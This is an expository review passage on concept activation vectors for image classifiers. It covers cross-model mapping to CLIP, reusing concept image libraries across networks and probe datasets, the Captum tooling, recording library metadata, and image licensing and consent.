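Several methods try to avoid relearning vectors by mapping one network's activations to another's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, run the ImageNet training pictures through both an ordinary image network and CLIP. They then fit a matrix W and a constant b that predict CLIP's vector for each picture from the network's activations f(x):

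minimise the average of ‖Wᵀf(x) + b − CLIP(x)‖²

CLIP can turn any phrase into a vector c, so the network now has a score for any concept that someone can put into words. The score also gives a vector in the network's own space, because, before any rescaling,

c · (Wᵀf(x) + b) = (Wc) · f(x) + c · b

Wc is therefore the equivalent of a classifier's concept vector. The researchers fit W once, and each new concept then requires only a phrase.

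On RIVAL10, a set of pictures with attribute labels, this method detected attributes with an average AUC of 0.8 without training on the labels. A concept bottleneck model built on the scores was 93.8% accurate. Mapping in the other direction, from CLIP to an ordinary network, worked less well. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's vectors having fewer numbers than the ordinary network's, which makes the network's activations harder to predict.

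The map can also introduce confounders. If a network detects zebras but not stripes, the map can best predict CLIP's response to stripes by relying on the network's zebra activations. The resulting "stripes" vector may then work on ImageNet pictures but fail on a striped shirt. A mapped vector therefore needs the same tests as any other concept vector, and those tests require example images.

Researchers still use such maps. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses one to describe in words what a classifier's decision depends on. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits maps in both directions and notes that CLIP's text and image vectors lie in separate regions of its space. A map fitted on image vectors may therefore be less reliable for text vectors.

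If two networks have the same number of activations, a rotation may be enough to move concept vectors between them. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) estimates a rotation from 3,000 photographs of neutral faces, then uses it to move emotion vectors from one model to the other. Estimating the rotation doesn't require emotion labels, but both models must process the same photographs.

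An accurate map between two models' activations doesn't guarantee that their concepts match. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of models and tested separately whether one model's activations could be predicted from the other's and whether individual concepts corresponded. Training for one property didn't reliably produce the other. Some concepts may also have no counterpart in another model. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which learns a common set of concepts for three vision models, found some that were active in only one.

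When a library already has images, relearning the vectors is usually the better choice because it takes little time. Ramaswamy and colleagues needed less than 15 minutes on one graphics card to run about 30,000 pictures through a ResNet18, and less than two minutes on an ordinary processor to train each linear model. At that rate, a new bank for 170 concepts would take at most about six hours. The difference of means is on average 46 times faster, according to a result cited in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. Mapping is more useful for quickly trying out concepts that have no images yet.

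### Evidence that example images can be reused

Abid and colleagues describe concepts as "broadly reusable within a data domain" and conclude that researchers can share them. They don't define "domain", but their examples suggest they mean a broad category such as everyday photographs or skin photographs.

The main evidence on reuse with everyday photographs comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who used the same 170 concepts with a different network, CLIP's ResNet50. Besides the CIFAR tests described earlier, which had mixed results, they tested 20 kinds of object from COCO-Stuff, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They chose objects that often appear with another particular object, such as wine glasses with dining tables. The concept model's mean average precision was 0.741, compared with 0.770 for the original model.

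The second study shows that moving a library to another network is practical, but it is weak evidence that the concepts kept their meaning, because random vectors can also support an accurate classifier. Two of the three people who built the library also worked on the second study, so it isn't an independent test.

Abid and colleagues built a concept for skin hair from images in ISIC, a collection of close-up pictures of skin lesions. They used the concept to explain a network trained on Fitzpatrick17k, whose pictures come from online atlases. CCE's explanation for one misclassified photograph was too much hair, which a dermatologist found plausible. But the concept had only ten images, and the researchers didn't remove the hair from the photograph to see whether the prediction changed.

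When a library combines collections, the positive and negative images for a concept should come from the same collection or the same mix of collections. If the images of hairy skin come from ISIC and those of hairless skin from an atlas, for example, the concept vector will also include the difference between a magnified close-up and an ordinary photograph.

The Derm7pt images gave good results in one study and poor results in another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used them with a network trained on a different collection of skin lesion images. Blue-white veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks counted towards malignancy, while regular streaks and typical pigment networks counted towards a benign lesion, as in medical practice. But in the melanoma network examined in *Explaining Explainability*, vectors for opposite concepts from Derm7pt were often too similar to support an explanation.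 Reusing images saves collecting new ones, but the vectors still need to be tested in each new network.

### Two datasets and one scene classifier

The strongest evidence against easy reuse comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues. They used three methods to explain one network, a ResNet18 that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. Their two probe datasets were ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103), both parts of Broden.

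The simplest method predicts the network's answers from the concept labels of each picture and treats the concepts with the largest weights as the explanation. The two datasets often gave different lists:

| Scene | Top concepts from ADE20k | Top concepts from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
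| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Another method, NetDissect, labels individual activations, which the study calls neurons. It scores each concept by how well the regions where a neuron is strongly active match the regions that people labelled with that concept, dividing the overlap by the combined area. NetDissect gave very different labels with the two datasets to 60 of 123 neurons according to the main text, and to 69 according to the appendix. For example, it labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

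In some of these cases, one label has much better support than the other, so the two are not equally arbitrary. One neuron scored 0.042 for "tent" with ADE20k, just above the 0.04 needed to count as a match, and 0.279 for "bus" with Pascal. The neuron probably does respond to buses, and "tent" may be merely the best of several poor matches. Someone who has only the ADE20k result could still be misled, because they would see only the "tent" label.

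The researchers computed concept vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal. Linear classifiers detected the concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (reported as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the table). The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock".

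### Why the datasets disagree

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the main cause is how often concepts appear in each dataset. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. With 60% of each dataset used for training, that is about 730 training pictures with dogs in Pascal and 60 in ADE20k. A method that finds weights for "dog" therefore has many more examples to learn from in Pascal, including more coincidences, such as a few dogs in pictures that the network classified as corn fields.

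The frequency of dogs can also affect the vectors for other concepts, because dogs appear among their negatives. Chairs are in 13.5% of Pascal pictures and 16.7% of ADE20k pictures. Even if no picture with a chair showed a dog, dogs would appear in only 14% of Pascal's negatives for "chair" and 0.6% of ADE20k's. A difference of means would then give the dog direction a weight of −0.14 with Pascal and −0.006 with ADE20k. One such difference is far too small to make the two "chair" vectors almost perpendicular, though many could add up.

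The images also differ in ways these frequencies don't capture. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show the whole room. As a result, "bed" appears with fur and faces in Pascal and with lamps and curtains in ADE20k. Similarly, only Pascal's tree farm images include people.

### What a low cosine similarity proves

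In a layer with 512 activations, the similarity between two random directions typically lies within about 0.04 of zero. The results for "bag" and "rock" therefore look like those for unrelated directions, even though the classifiers recognise both concepts. But the study compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores they produce, and vectors with a low similarity can still give the same explanation.

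Take two vectors for one concept, (0.3, 0.95, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.95). Both have a length of about 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.09. The result depends on the class:

| Gradient of the class | Sensitivity, first vector | Sensitivity, second vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The vectors agree exactly for one class and give opposite results for the other. Low similarity therefore means that the explanations may differ. Comparing the sensitivities or TCAV scores from both sets shows whether they do.

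The way Ramaswamy and colleagues computed the vectors may also explain part of the low similarity. They used logistic regression, and Pahde and colleagues showed that a classifier's direction also depends on variation unrelated to the concept. The average of 0.08 would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between vectors for the same concept learned from two halves of one dataset, and between vectors for different concepts. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) makes the second comparison. Its two vectors for an object's orientation, learned from different sets of pictures, had a similarity of at most 0.20, but in most cases they were still more similar to each other than to vectors for other concepts.

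The lists for hockey arenas and corn fields are better evidence that the dataset can change an explanation, because they don't depend on comparing directions. Some of the differences may come from the available labels, since a method can't return "ice rink" if no pictures in the dataset have that label. Even then, the user still gets a different explanation of the same network.

### Matching the network's training data

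Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. The test described earlier, in which they retrained a network's last layer to imitate its original predictions, can help identify one. For a bird classifier tested on pictures from its own collection, the retrained layer matched 89.3% of the predictions, well above the scene classifier's match rates for Pascal and ADE20k. The source with the highest match rate is probably the closest to the training data, if the sources being compared are similar in size.

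Taking concept examples only from the network's training data would cause other problems. If every dog in that data was in snow, then its pictures of snow will mostly show dogs, and the vector for "snow" will partly represent dogs. The training data may also lack the concept that explains a mistake. The pneumothorax network's training data had no side views, so researchers could find examples of "lateral view" only in other X-rays.

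A better rule is to match the camera, framing, resolution and general subject, while varying which things appear together. For the dog classifier, this means using photographs similar to its training pictures, some showing snow without dogs and others showing dogs without snow.

Ramaswamy and colleagues go further and conclude that an explanation applies only to pictures like those in the probe dataset. This seems too strong because their result comes from one scene classifier and two datasets, a limit they acknowledge. But their result is a good reason to repeat the earlier check on the task's own pictures whenever a library is reused.

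### What is available in late 2026

Most projects share images or code and leave users to compute the vectors for their own network:

| Source | What is public | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Abid and colleagues | code for CCE and the list of 170 concepts | general concepts for everyday photographs |
| Tětková and colleagues | code for finding pictures through knowledge graphs | results can change as Wikimedia Commons changes |
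| Astolfi and colleagues | generated pictures of 41 concepts | less variety than real photographs |
| *Explaining Explainability* | Elements, with known concepts and classes | simple artificial objects |
| *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* | code for its experiments on stability | for studying vectors, not a library |

Captum, a free toolkit for explaining networks built with PyTorch, is the most practical starting point for computing concept vectors. It includes TCAV but not a concept library. In Captum's *TCAV Image* tutorial, users download 120 pictures each of striped, zigzagged and dotted patterns from Broden and put them, along with random pictures, into folders.

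Captum appears to be maintained. Anaconda's package page, *captum*, lists an update on 17 April 2026, and the package requires fairly recent software (Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later), according to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. But TCAV itself may not be improving, since the highlights of version 0.8.0 in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* are mainly new tools for tracing predictions to training examples and improvements to other explanation methods.

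The original code by Kim and colleagues is still public but looks less active. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 17 open issues and a last change in July 2024. The code is still useful for reproducing published results, but Captum is a safer choice for new work.

### What a shared library should record

Users can't judge whether a library suits their network from a folder of pictures named "stripes". Ramaswamy and colleagues encourage developers of concept methods to publish a fact sheet and the results of checks like theirs. For a library, each concept needs its own record. An invented example might look like this:

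| Field | Entry for "stripes" |
|---|---|
| Definition | parallel bands of alternating colour on any surface, not counting shadows |
| Version | 1.2, with a list of changes since 1.1 |
| Positive images | 100 files, each with its source, creator, licence and download date |
| Rule for negatives | 100 pictures of the same kinds of object and setting without stripes |
| Labellers | two people, with a kappa of 0.85 on 50 pictures that both labelled |
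| Processing | how the images were cropped, resized and saved |
| Accuracy | results for each network and layer, on the library's pictures and on the task's |

For objects, the definition can include a Wikidata identifier, which is more precise than a word.

Version numbers matter because small changes are easy to lose track of. Abid and colleagues describe a library of 170 concepts and use 168 of them after testing, but say their random comparison drew from 150. With numbered versions, readers could tell whether these figures refer to different lists or one is a mistake.

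If researchers also share vectors, they should record the exact network weights, the layer, how they prepared the images, and how they computed and rescaled the vectors. Writing only "TCAV" leaves the method unclear, because the original code uses a support vector machine by default but also offers logistic regression, and other versions use the difference of means. CCE also requires each classifier's intercept and the largest amount of the concept measured in any example. Further training changes the network, so the old vectors may no longer be valid.

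Altered example images can change an explanation, so users need to know where each file came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

### Licences and consent

A toolkit's licence covers only its code. Captum's BSD licence permits reuse and modification but gives users no rights to the photographs they download for it. The licences of image collections can be unclear. Ramaswamy and colleagues list a BSD licence for ADE20k but describe Pascal's as "unknown", although researchers have used both for years. Anyone who combines several collections into a library has to track the terms for each image as well as for the library as a whole.

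When a licence allows research but not redistribution, a library can contain file names or links with its labels, and users can download the images from the original source. But links stop working, so two people who download the same library a year apart may get different images and therefore different vectors. A list of checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents, would at least let them detect missing or changed files.

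A copyright licence comes from a picture's rights holder and doesn't show that the people in the picture agreed to its use. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that some pictures in their datasets show people who did not consent and who may be identifiable. The concern is greater for concepts such as "dark skin" or "gender", because labelling the pictures also assigns each person to a category. For many concepts, close-ups of skin or clothing avoid the problem. Medical images need permission that covers sharing as well as the original study. If someone withdraws consent, the maintainers should remove the picture and publish a new version, and users should delete their copies and recompute the vectors.
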